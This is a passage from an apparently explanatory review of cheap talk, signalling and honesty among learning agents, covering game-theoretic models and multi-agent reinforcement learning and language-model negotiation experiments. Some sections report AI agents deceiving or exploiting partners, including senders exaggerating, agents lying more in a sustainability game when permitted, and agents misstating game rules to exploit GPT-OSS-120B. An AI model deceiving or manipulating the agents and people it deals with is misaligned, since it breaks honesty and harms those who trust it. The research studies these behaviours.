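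In simulations the sender used one or a few messages for all the highest states. It used a nearly separate message for each lower state, but kept inflating its claims. At a low state it learned to copy the message of a state above it, and at states further up it moved on to higher messages. Eventually it sent the lowest message only when exploring at random. The receiver then treated that message as uninformative and chose 0.5, so the sender began to use it at states nearer the middle, and the cycle continued. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator.

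The sender and receiver both earned more than in the best equilibrium. The sender always exaggerated, but the receiver knew what each message meant at the time and corrected for it. Below the cutoff, the sender's messages at any given moment conveyed almost all of its information.

This result depends heavily on the receiver's knowledge. The proofs extend to a receiver that learns from experience, as long as it learns faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that with a slower receiver, the sender would keep overcorrecting for behaviour that had already changed, and communication might collapse into babbling.

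Reducing exploration slowly helped when the agents' interests matched, but it lowered the sender's payoff when the sender was biased. No single schedule suited both cases, so a designer would need to know whether the agents' interests matched to choose the right one.

### Settling down or cycling

The two studies of Crawford and Sobel's game conflict over the same range of biases. With six states, the instability theorem applies to every bias above 0.1, but Condorelli and Furlan found that their agents settled when the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, and also when it was higher. The number of states therefore cannot explain the disagreement.

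| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | learns from its own payoffs | knows the sender's current code, or learns faster than the sender |
| Exploration | fades to zero | falls to a low level and stays there |
| Outcome with a biased sender | agents settle near an equilibrium | the sender's code keeps changing |
| Information | at most what an equilibrium allows, in most runs | more than the best equilibrium allows |

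At a bias of 0.16, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver chooses 0.1 for the two lowest states and 0.7 for the rest. When the state is 0.2, the sender's ideal choice is 0.36, so it would rather send a spare message if that led the receiver to choose 0.5. If exploration never stops and the receiver interprets messages correctly, a spare message leads to 0.5 and the equilibrium fails. If exploration fades out, the sender stops using the spare message and the receiver has no occasion to revise its response to it. Condorelli and Furlan report that when they gave the sender more messages than it needed, the receiver ended up responding to the extra ones in ways that gave the sender no reason to use them.

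The receiver's speed also matters. A receiver that knows the code changes its action as soon as the messages show a faint regularity. A receiver that chooses among eleven actions and learns from noisy payoffs may not react at all, and until it does, the sender has nothing to learn. Permanent exploration has a clearer role in the instability proof than the receiver's speed, but neither paper varies the two separately. Running Condorelli and Furlan's agents with a little permanent exploration would show whether exploration alone is enough to start the cycles.

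The 2018 negotiation agents match neither set of assumptions. Their entropy bonus kept them exploring, as in the model that cycles, but both sides had to learn from their own rewards, as in the model that settles. Failure to settle on a code is therefore weak evidence that such agents' messages are useless, because the most informative senders in these studies never settled either.

### Signals between opponents

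Biologists and philosophers have asked similar questions about signals that evolve among animals. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues write in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that research on these games long relied mostly on static equilibria and only more recently turned to how behaviour changes over time. The choice of method matters most when interests are completely opposed. As Noukhovitch and colleagues note, Elliott Wagner proved in 2012 that some information can pass even in a zero-sum signalling game, as long as behaviour never converges.

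The two-state model behaves this way when interests are opposed. As play cycles around the babbling equilibrium, the symbols usually depend on what the sender knows, and the receiver responds to them. But half the time the receiver is following a code that the sender has already reversed. Over a full cycle, the receiver therefore guesses right no more often than by chance, and neither agent gains on average from the information sent.

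Conflict can also take forms that a single bias does not capture. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example with three equally likely states. The receiver's favourite act differs between states 1 and 2, but in each state it is worth 10 to the receiver and 2 to the sender. A compromise act is worth 8 to the receiver and 10 to the sender in both states. In state 3 their interests agree completely. The sender uses one message for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. After the first message, the receiver chooses the compromise, because guessing its favourite would average only 5. Both benefit from the sender's vagueness. The sender averages 10, and the receiver averages 8.7 instead of the 6.7 it could get without messages.

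Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, generated thousands of sender-receiver games with three states, three messages, three acts and random payoffs. They measured common interest by how closely the sender's and receiver's rankings of the acts matched in each state, from 0 (opposite) to 1 (identical). They searched 1,500 games at each level of common interest for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts depended on the state, which is possible only if messages carry information and the receiver uses it.

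The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. Even identical rankings did not guarantee one, because in about one in nine of those games the same act is best in every state and the receiver has no need to listen. A few games with opposite rankings in every state still had an informative equilibrium. In the following example from the paper, each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

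| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The sender sends "circle" in state 1, "square" in state 3, and either signal with equal probability in state 2. The receiver chooses act 1 after "circle". After "square" it chooses act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise. The receiver would rather choose act 3 in state 1, but "circle" might also mean state 2, where act 3 would earn it nothing, so it chooses act 1 as a compromise.

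The acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58, yet the messages help neither agent. The sender averages 3 and the receiver 3.33, which is what they would earn if the receiver ignored the messages and always chose act 1. By the 2021 study's standard, this is not communication. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez acknowledge that the equilibrium is fragile, because the receiver would lose nothing by ignoring the messages, though they found others that are less fragile. They do not claim that such equilibria exist when the payoffs in every state add up to a constant, as the payoffs do on the circle at 180 degrees.

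Their method finds equilibria but does not test whether agents would learn them. The learners in the other studies would have difficulty reaching an equilibrium that benefits nobody and depends on exact probabilities.

### What a reporting game leaves out of negotiation

In all of these games, one agent knows something and the other acts. When two agents divide a pepper and a cherry, both have private values, send messages and make decisions. How much their interests conflict also depends on those values. If A likes the pepper and B likes the cherry, their interests barely conflict, but neither knows this until one of them reveals something. A receiver can learn how much to discount messages from a sender with a fixed bias, but a negotiator would need to adjust that discount for every partner and every pool of items.

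In a reporting game, the receiver always gets to act, so talks cannot break down. This removes one of the main reasons for honesty in bargaining. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a keen buyer admits that she is keen because feigning indifference might lose her the trade, but a sender that exaggerates its state in a reporting game does not face that risk.

The game on the circle also removes a reason for silence, because both agents lose 90 when the messages are empty and neither has an advantage. In the re-run negotiation game, agent A hid its offers because it was already winning. Varying the bias in a reporting game does not reproduce such an advantage.

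Finally, the receiver in these simulations gets information only through messages. This makes communication easy to measure, since any improvement over guessing must come from the messages. But the agents have no offers to learn from, so the simulations cannot test whether self-interested negotiators neglect the message channel because their visible offers already convey what they are willing to reveal.

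## Changing the rewards or repeating the game

The researchers who varied the bias took each agent's reward as given and measured how much the agents could still tell each other. A designer can also reduce the conflict by making each agent's reward depend partly on the other's payoff, or keep the rewards and have the same agents play repeatedly. Either change can achieve more than cheap talk in a single game. Garrido-Merchán calculates the limit for a single game of chicken, in which each player would like to stand firm while the other gives way. The players' combined payoff is 9.33 in the equilibrium where each chooses at random, and at most 10.5 with a coordinating signal. They would earn 12 if both gave way, but no equilibrium of a single game gives them that total.

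### How much sharing honesty requires

Suppose each side in Crawford and Sobel's game receives its own payoff plus w times the other side's. The following calculation extends their model and is not one of their results. The rewards become

Sender: −(a − ω − b)² − w(a − ω)²

Receiver: −(a − ω)² − w(a − ω − b)²

Each reward peaks at a weighted average of the two actions that the sides originally wanted. The sender now wants ω + b/(1 + w) and the receiver wants ω + wb/(1 + w), so the effective bias is

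b(1 − w)/(1 + w)

The game otherwise keeps its form, so the earlier limit on the number of intervals applies to this smaller bias. At b = 0.3, the most informative equilibria are:

| Weight w | Effective bias | Distinct messages | Receiver's own loss | Sender's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.041 | 0.071 |
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 4 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
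| 1 | 0 | one for every state (full truth) | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The last two columns leave out the shared part of the reward. Measured by its original reward alone, each side still does better as w rises, because it gains more from the extra information than it loses by compromising on the action. A little sharing is enough for some communication, since two messages become possible once w exceeds 1/11. At w = 0.8, each side gets about nine-tenths of the improvement that full sharing would bring.

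Sharing rewards is much less effective when only one side does it. If only the sender puts weight w on the other's payoff, the effective bias is b/(1 + w), which never reaches zero. At w = 1 it is still 0.15, which allows only two messages. A third would require the sender to weight the receiver's payoff more than 2.6 times as heavily as its own. The formula is the same if only the receiver puts weight on the other's payoff.

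In a negotiation, the weight w that each agent puts on the other's reward determines which items both agents want. A would give up an item only if w times B's value for it exceeds A's own value. Suppose A values the pepper at 8 and the cherry at 2, and B values them at 2 and 8. Once w is above 1/4, A is willing to give up the cherry and B no longer wants the pepper, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

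The more equally the agents value an item, the more reward sharing it takes before only one of them wants it. At w = 1/2, both agents want an item unless one values it more than twice as much as the other does. If values are spread evenly from zero upwards, the share of items that both want is 1 − w, which is a half at w = 1/2 and a fifth at w = 0.8. Cao and colleagues tested only weights of 0 and 1, so their experiment cannot show whether less prosociality would have been enough.

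Sharing gives the agents a reason to be honest, but babbling remains an equilibrium, so they still have to find a code.

### The risk of trusting an agent that does not share

In the earlier game with b = 0.3 and w = 1, the receiver believes every report and adds 0.15, which puts its action halfway between what the two sides originally wanted. If a self-interested sender replaces the one the receiver trained with, the new sender can get exactly the action it wants by overstating the state by 0.15. This fails only near the top of the scale, where there is no room to overstate that much.

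| Sender | Receiver's own loss | Sender's own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, and the receiver knows it | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Self-interested, and the receiver knows it | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Self-interested, but the receiver thinks it shares | 0.084 | 0.001 |

The deceived receiver loses slightly more than the 0.083 lost by a self-interested receiver that ignores every message. If the receiver recognises that the sender is self-interested, only two messages remain credible, and both sides lose more than they would if both shared. Selfishness benefits the sender only when the receiver fails to recognise it.

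In the 2018 community experiment, self-interested agents took at least 97 per cent of what the pool was worth to them when paired with prosocial partners who could not see their offers. A designer who controls both agents can avoid this problem, but if the designer controls only one, making it prosocial lets others exploit it.

### Rewarding messages that change behaviour

A designer can also reward the sender for influencing its listeners, without including the other agent's payoff in the reward. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two games in which five agents collect apples worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy picking destroys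 the supply. In both games, everyone does better if more agents cooperate, but each agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or restraint to the others.

At every step each agent sent one symbol, which all the others received at the next step. When the researchers trained the messages only on the sender's apples, the symbols had almost no connection with what listeners did next. They then added a reward for influence. For one listener, the reward for message m is

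Σ p(a | m) · log [p(a | m) / p(a)]

summed over the listener's possible actions a. Here p(a | m) is the probability of the action after message m, and p(a) is the average of that probability over all the messages the sender might have sent in the same situation. The sender adds up this amount for all its listeners.

Suppose a listener goes to the river with probability 0.9 after "circle" and 0.1 after "square", and the sender sends each symbol half the time. The listener then goes half the time on average, so sending "circle" earns 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the listener ignored the symbols, the reward would be zero. Averaged over the sender's messages, this reward is the quantity that Lowe and colleagues used to detect listening.

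The influence reward trained only the agents' choice of symbols, while they chose their movements only to get apples. The table gives the group's total score at the end of training.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No messages and no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Reward for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Reward for influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |

Jaques and colleagues report that agents rewarded for influential messages learned faster than agents with the same channel but no such reward, and scored higher for most of training. The results are from the best settings the researchers found, with five random seeds each.

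The agents rewarded for influence through their actions did at least as well without a message channel. In one run of Cleanup, the influential agent moved only to go after apples, so others could tell from its movements whether there were apples they could not see. Ordinary actions could convey information in place of messages, as visible offers could in the negotiation game.

### Influence and manipulation

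An agent that changes another's behaviour may gain at the other's expense. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this danger when agents influence each other through actions, but argue that messages are safer because a listener can ignore them. The listener learns only from the reward for apples it collects itself, so it should respond only to messages that help it. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

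Settings that help agents learn could raise both their responsiveness and their score, which may explain the correlation. The argument also applies to the average effect of listening, so a channel can be useful even if it carries some lies. Suppose a listener gains 2 points by following a true message and loses 3 by following a false one. If 70 per cent of the messages are true, following them all still earns 0.5 points on average. The researchers add that a sender that lies loses influence later because their agents meet repeatedly, and that this may not hold in one-shot interactions.

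In Cleanup, the version that worked best gave no reward for apples to the message policy, the part of the agent that chose the symbols. The message policy therefore had nothing to gain from deceiving a rival about where the apples were. This makes the messages more trustworthy, but the result is not evidence of honesty between self-interested senders. In Harvest, the message policy kept its full reward for apples alongside the influence reward, so the conflict of interest remained and the result is more relevant to self-interested senders.

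The influence reward could also have helped by solving the joint exploration problem, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of changing the incentives. Eccles and colleagues found no significant benefit from rewarding influence in their cooperative tasks. Neither apple game tests negotiation, because the agents make no offers and have no private values for the items.

Jaques and colleagues tried partial reward sharing in the same games, without a message channel. Each agent received its own reward plus a weight times the sum of the others' rewards. Of the weights they tried between 0 and 2, 0.85 worked best in both games. It raised the group's total, but the agents divided the gains very unequally. In Cleanup, at least one agent earned nothing whenever the group scored more than 20 points in total, which an agent can accept if it values the group's total.

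### When a lie has consequences later

Cao and colleagues conjectured that repeated play could make honesty benefit agents even if they remain self-interested, much as it can with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a lie gains the sender g once and costs it c in every later round, because the receiver stops believing it. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It can also stand for the chance that there is a next round. The total future loss is c(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = cδ/(1 − δ), so honesty pays if

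δ ≥ g/(g + c)

In the division of the pepper and the cherry, A promises B the cherry, but its actual offer is hidden. A gets 8 if the offer matches its promise and 10 if it claims both items, so g, the gain from breaking the promise, is 2. A's loss depends on what happens once B stops trusting it. The table assumes that the same items and values come up in every round.

| After the lie | A's average payoff per round | Later loss c | Smallest δ for honesty |
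|---|---|---|---|
| They never agree again | 0 | 8 | 0.20 |
| They take turns getting everything | 5 | 3 | 0.40 |
| A always gets everything | 10 | none | no δ is enough |

The last row resembles the re-run of the negotiation game, in which A won nearly everything when offers were hidden. In that case, A would lose nothing if B stopped trusting it, so repetition alone would not make A honest. B could punish A for lying by refusing all of its offers. B would lose nothing by refusing, because it gets nothing anyway, but it would have to learn to do so.

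The receiver also has to notice the lie. If B detects only one lie in four, the smallest δ in the second row rises from 0.40 to 0.73. B can easily catch a false description of an offer, because it sees which items it receives. Lies about private values are harder to catch. A never learns what the cherry was worth to B, so it could only look for suspicious patterns over many rounds. In the 2018 game, a value of 8 or more should come up in about 3 draws out of 11, so a partner that reports such values most of the time is probably exaggerating.

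The agents therefore need a memory of earlier rounds, which the 2018 agents lacked. Fully rational agents would also need to be unsure which round is the last. If they knew, they could lie in the last round without being punished later. Honesty in the round before would then not make others trust them in the last one, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

Even when all these conditions hold, it is still an equilibrium for nobody ever to believe anybody, and ordinary learners tend to end up in outcomes like this. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) traces the finding to a 1996 experiment by Sandholm and Crites, whose agents learned to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Later researchers found the same with policy-gradient methods. A likely reason is that lying doesn't hurt an agent later until its partner has learned to punish,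 and the partner has little reason to learn to punish if punishing never changes anyone's behaviour.

### Promises and reputations in repeated games

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, avoided this learning problem by giving an algorithm, S#, both a set of strategies and the words to describe them. S# calculates the strategies from a description of the game, sets aside those that seem unable to earn its target average payoff, and favors those that fit its partner's latest proposal. Its current strategy also determines which messages it sends from a list of 19 set phrases, including proposals, threats and praise.

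In the last of three studies, 66 people played three repeated games, including chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with S#. The researchers hid who the partner was and limited people to the same phrases as S#. Neither human pairs nor pairs of a person and S# often established cooperation without messages, but both cooperated about twice as often when they could send them.

Pairs of S# algorithms did better than pairs of people. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to S# usually carrying out the plans it announced, while many people broke some of their promises, and to S# rarely stopping cooperation once both sides were cooperating consistently. They estimate that people would have done nearly as well as S# if they had behaved the same way.

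The study shows that cheap talk can help players with separate payoffs if they play repeatedly and share a vocabulary. It does not show that agents would learn to be honest. S#'s promises are reliable because its designers derived them from the strategy it is about to follow. Cao and colleagues objected that both the phrases and their effects on behaviour were hard-coded, and suggested testing whether a learning algorithm could discover the same behaviour.

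One of the games in Crandall's studies is closer to dividing a pool of items. Two players take turns choosing from nine blocks until each has three. They can settle for 18 points each, or alternate between rounds who gets 40 points and who gets 10, for an average of 25 each. An early version of S# that sent messages but did not respond to them earned substantially more with human partners when it could talk. Both players could see what every set of blocks was worth, so the messages could help them agree on a plan, but neither player had private values to reveal.

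A reputation can make a lie more harmful to the liar, because partners who were never deceived may also stop trusting them. Recent studies of reputation do not settle whether it leads agents to believe cheap talk in negotiations. In *Emergence of cooperation (2026)*, agents learn by trial and error, and those with better reputations give more weight to what they learn from their neighbours. Reputation widened the range of conditions under which the agents cooperated, but this result does not show whether they would believe cheap talk. *When Agents Lie (2026)* examines lying in repeated games about common resources and public goods, which are also not negotiations.

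*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a sustainability game in which language-model agents can make declarations to each other. The researchers varied whether the agents had a memory of reputations and whether they had explicit permission to lie.

| | No reputation memory | Reputation memory |
|---|---|---|
| Lying not permitted | 26% survived | 32% survived |
| Lying permitted | 40% survived | 47% survived |

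Memory improved survival, but permission to lie improved it more and also led to more attacks. Survival is therefore a poor measure of honesty in this game, so the improvement from memory is not evidence that agents stopped lying. The game is also not a negotiation over items.

### Learners that anticipate their partner's learning

The learning algorithm that Cao and colleagues had in mind was LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Where an ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed, LOLA predicts how the partner will update its policy, then chooses its own change to do well after that update. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters and Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted learning step, it maximises

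V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where V₁ is the first agent's expected payoff. This approach is called opponent shaping, because the agent can act now in order to influence what its partner learns. It keeps the agent self-interested, unlike a prosocial reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

Duque and colleagues developed a simpler method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average behaviour in the same situation. In the policy-gradient update, Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage A₁ with

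A₁ + k · P · A₂

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, P is a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, and k is a positive constant. Suppose a generous offer costs the agent 1 now, benefits its partner by 3, and k is 0.5. If the interaction has gone well and P is 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to make the offer. If it has gone badly and P is −2, the total is −4 and the agent becomes less likely to make it. The rule therefore produces reciprocity.

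In tests on a repeated version of the 2018 negotiation game, ordinary self-interested learners claimed as much as possible of every item. Agents trained on the sum of rewards cooperated with each other but kept cooperating with self-interested agents that exploited them. The shaping agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation. However, the agents knew each other's values and had no message channel, so the tests could not show whether talk becomes credible.

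*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) added both private information and messages. In its game, Trust-and-Split, two language models divide ten coins in each round. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1, so neither knows its own value until it learns the other's hand. Each sends a cheap-talk message, then both claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. Both see the hands and claims before the next round, which exposes any lie.

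These are close to the conditions under which Cao and colleagues expected honesty to emerge. The best joint strategy is for both agents to report their hands truthfully and let the winner take all the coins, which earns each an average of 50 per round. The table shows what the trained agents earned.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Self-interested | 27.5 | 27.5 |
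| Trained on the sum | Trained on the sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum | Self-interested | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Shaping | Shaping | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Shaping | Self-interested | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Shaping | Trained on the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Ordinary self-interested learners still ignored messages despite repetition and exposure. They reported their hands honestly, then claimed every coin regardless of what they heard. Their honesty was probably left over from the models' earlier training, since an agent has no reason to lie or tell the truth when its message cannot change the other agent's claim.

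The shaping agents used what they heard, claiming nearly all the coins with a winning hand and few with a losing one. They also punished a greedy partner and returned to cooperation when the partner did. But in two of the eight training runs the agents became greedy anyway, and all three runs using the same settings on a model from another family broke down. The method also needs an estimate of the partner's advantages during training, which a real negotiating partner might not provide.

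Piche and colleagues then froze the shaping agents and trained new self-interested agents against them by the ordinary method. The new agents learned to cooperate because acting greedily no longer earned them more. Agents of the same kind, trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger language model that did not adapt, learned to exploit it. They sometimes misstated which hand wins, and GPT-OSS-120B gave up coins it should have claimed.

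This comparison supports the idea behind the conjecture, since a partner that punishes can make cooperation worthwhile for an ordinary self-interested learner. However, the shaping agents punished greedy claims, and the experiment does not show whether they would also punish a false message that did them no harm. The agents also started with a shared language, and none could refuse a division. A direct test of the conjecture would keep the rewards unchanged and give agents with invented symbols a memory of past negotiations and the ability to reject offers.

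## Making messages binding, checkable or costly

Shared rewards and repeated play make honesty worthwhile by changing what agents earn from it. A designer can instead change the messages. Cheap talk is non-binding, unverifiable and free to send. Removing any one of these properties can make a message credible, even between self-interested agents that meet only once.

### Offers that take effect

Suppose it is B's turn to propose a division, and B values either the cherry at 8 and the pepper at 2, or the reverse. If B proposes to take only the cherry and A accepts, B gets 8 if it prefers the cherry but only 2 if it prefers the pepper. B would have asked for the pepper if it preferred it, so A can infer that B prefers the cherry. The offer informs a rival because B is bound by the division if A accepts, which is why visible offers could carry information between self-interested agents in the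 2018 experiment.

An offer still reveals only part of what its sender knows. Suppose B's values for the two items can be any pair that adds up to 10, a refusal ends the game, and A accepts a claim to one item with probability 0.9 and a claim to both with probability 0.5. B expects 0.9v from claiming an item it values at v and 5 from claiming both, so it claims one item only if v is above about 5.6.

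| B's value for the cherry | What B claims |
|---|---|
| above 5.6 | the cherry |
| 4.4 to 5.6 | both items |
| below 4.4 | the pepper |

A learns which of three ranges contains B's value, but cannot tell a value of 6 from a value of 9. Offers are also binding only if the other side accepts them. B loses very little by opening with a demand it expects A to refuse, so that demand can be nearly as uninformative as cheap talk.

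A promise attached to the deal can bind in the same way. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller whose product quality is too hard to describe or check, but anyone can see whether the product breaks down. A promise to pay 10 after a breakdown costs the seller 1 on average if one product in ten breaks down, and 5 if half do. In Michael Spence's earlier model with many competing sellers, better firms offer larger warranties, so the warranty signals quality.

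Grossman reaches a different result for a single seller facing buyers who dislike risk. The most valuable contract the two sides can make is a full warranty at the highest price the buyer would pay. The seller would offer less cover only if this earned him more, and the extra profit would have to come from the buyer, so buyers reject any contract with less cover. The seller therefore offers a full warranty whatever the quality of the product. Buyers can't infer quality from the contract, but they don't need to know it because they are fully covered.

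A similar promise would remove the incentive to lie about hidden offers in the negotiation game. A gains 2 by promising B the cherry and secretly claiming both items. If A had to transfer more than 2 to B whenever its actual offer differed from the one it described, lying would leave A worse off.

### Why silence looks like bad news

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) distinguishes cheap talk from checkable claims by the messages each type of sender can send. In cheap talk, every type can send every message. When claims are checkable, some messages are available only to the types for which they are true, so a sender can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie.

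Grossman uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Suppose a box holds 10, 20, 30 or 80 apples with equal probability, and the seller knows the number. He can print a label, which must be true, or leave the box blank. Buyers pay 1 for each apple they expect to find.

If all four sellers left their boxes blank, buyers would pay the average, 35, so the seller with 80 apples would earn more by printing a label. Buyers know this, so they rule out 80 when they see a blank box, which lowers the average of the remaining possibilities.

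| Step | Possible contents of a blank box | Price of a blank box | Seller who gains by labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 80 | 35 | 80 |
| 2 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 10, 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | none |

Only the seller with 10 apples has no reason to print a label, so buyers assume that a seller without a label has 10. Economists call this unravelling. It also happens with vague labels. If a seller promises at least 20 apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly 20, because a seller with 30 would have promised at least 30.

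The result holds even if the seller does not care about the buyers. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves it for a salesman whose pay rises with his sales. He can always prove his product's true quality, so he never lets the buyer underestimate it. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if they are never too low, they cannot be too high either.

The proof depends on how the buyer would treat reports that the salesman never makes. Milgrom acknowledges another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only empty ones. He dismisses it because a rational buyer would not ignore precise evidence once he had it. But a learning agent could ignore such evidence, since it may never have seen any in training.

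Checkable messages should be easier to learn than cheap talk. A receiver can learn what "80 apples" means from any sender that reveals it, and the meaning does not change when the sender updates its policy. Silence is harder to interpret because its meaning still depends on which senders choose it.

### When silence remains ambiguous

Unravelling stops early if buyers are unsure whether the seller has evidence. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) attributes this exception to a 1985 paper by Dye. Suppose half the sellers in the apple example cannot prove how many apples they have, whatever the number. Buyers cannot tell these sellers from the ones with something to hide.

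There are now eight equally likely cases, one with evidence and one without for each of the four boxes. The four sellers without evidence have to leave their boxes blank. If the sellers who can prove they have 10 or 20 apples do the same, the average blank box holds (140 + 30)/6, or about 28.3 apples. Those two sellers gain from hiding their evidence, while a seller who can prove 30 still prints a label. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case in which quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller whose test shows low quality stays silent, and buyers take him for one whose test was inconclusive.

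Milgrom recognized that his theorem depends on a strong assumption. The buyer must be able to verify each reported fact and also the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows.

A cost of disclosure can also stop unravelling, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that it has to outweigh what some senders would gain by disclosing. In the apple example, a seller with 20 apples gains 10 by printing a label if buyers assume that a blank box holds 10. If the label costs 4, he still prints it, and unravelling proceeds as before. If it costs 12, printing it leaves him with 8, less than the 10 he gets by staying silent. Buyers then pay 15 for a blank box if the seller with 30 prints a label. But he may stay silent too, in which case they pay 20, so the same cost can lead to more than one outcome.

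The gap between the worst types therefore matters as much as the cost. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* studies senders who hold exact but possibly outdated observations of something that changes over time. As an observation gets older, each extra period of age makes less difference to its value, so any positive cost of certifying the age eventually exceeds that difference. Senders therefore certify fresh observations but not sufficiently old ones.

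Sometimes a receiver can check only some of what a sender knows. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who can prove where he studied and how he ranked in his class, but not that he is the best ulcer specialist in the world. The receiver may also lack the time to check everything. Milgrom describes an equilibrium in which a buyer can take in only some of the facts and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a product has test scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2 and the buyer can absorb two of them, the salesman reports 9 and 7. The buyer infers only that the other two are no higher than 7.

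Negotiators face this limit as well, because a rule that makes offers checkable leaves claims about private values as unreliable as before.

The learning agents in the 2021 masking experiment could choose which parts of their actual offers to disclose. According to the unravelling argument, B should have assumed a hidden offer was the greediest one possible, but A hid everything and B still learned to accept.

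Buyers of apples can punish silence by paying less, but B had little to gain by refusing. The unravelling argument applies only when the receiver has a better response to bad news than accepting it, and B either had no such response or had not learned one. The experiment therefore does not show that unravelling fails among learning agents when the receiver can respond profitably.

### Messages with a price

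A false claim is also less attractive if sending it lowers the sender's payoff. In Farrell and Rabin's example, the employer learns nothing from cheap talk if Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability. Her payoff from that job is 2, while her payoff from the undemanding one is 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low.

Now suppose Sally can take a difficult test before the employer decides, and the employer plans to give the demanding job to anyone who has taken it. The table gives Sally's payoffs from taking the test and from not taking it.

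| Cost of the test | High ability | Low ability | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | both |
| 0.5 for either type | 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 1 | both |
| 0.5 for high ability, 1.5 for low | 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 | only high ability |
| 1.5 for either type | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 | only high ability |
| 2.5 for either type | −0.5, 0 | −0.5, 1 | neither |

If both types take the test, the employer learns nothing from it and would offer everyone the undemanding job. The test separates the types if it costs a high-ability Sally less than the 2 she gains from the better job, and a low-ability Sally more than the 1 she gains from it. With the third cost, a high-ability Sally earns 1.5 instead of 0. The employer earns 2 on average, up from 1.5 without the test.

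Garrido-Merchán traces this kind of signalling to Spence's 1973 work, in which imitation has to cost the low type enough to deter it. The fourth row shows that charging both types the same fee also works if they differ enough in what they stand to gain, but the honest type then pays more than it would for a well-designed test.

Garrido-Merchán suggests that the fee for learning agents can be any resource that they value differently from one another, such as time, limited bandwidth, or a turn they could have used for something else.

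Suppose every extra turn in a negotiation carries a one-in-ten risk that the game ends with nothing, and A has offered B the pepper. If B refuses, its expected loss from that risk is 0.8 if the pepper is worth 8 to it and 0.2 if it is worth 2. Refusing is therefore a more believable sign that B dislikes the offer than a message that carries no risk. But the delay also puts A's payoff at risk.

A bandwidth limit makes an agent give something up to send a message, even without a fee. If B may send a request in only three of ten negotiations, each request leaves it with one fewer for later. B does best to save its requests for the items it values most, so A can infer from a request both that B wants the item and how much.

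Garrido-Merchán argues that a small cost can therefore help agents reach an informative equilibrium. This is plausible for rational players. Suppose the test costs 1.5 and nobody takes it because the employer ignores it. If Sally took it anyway, a rational employer could infer that she has high ability, because with low ability she could only lose by taking it. A learning employer would have to discover this from experience.

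A message fee also pushes the sender towards silence early in training, because the sender pays it but gains nothing until the receiver has learned to respond to messages. This makes the joint exploration problem worse, so a designer might do better to introduce the fee after the agents have formed a code.

### Choosing a reporting rule in advance

A sender can also gain credibility by committing to a reporting rule before it knows the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced this model, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. The sender chooses how likely each message is in each state, and the receiver knows the rule. The sender then learns the state and has to follow the rule even if it would now prefer another message.

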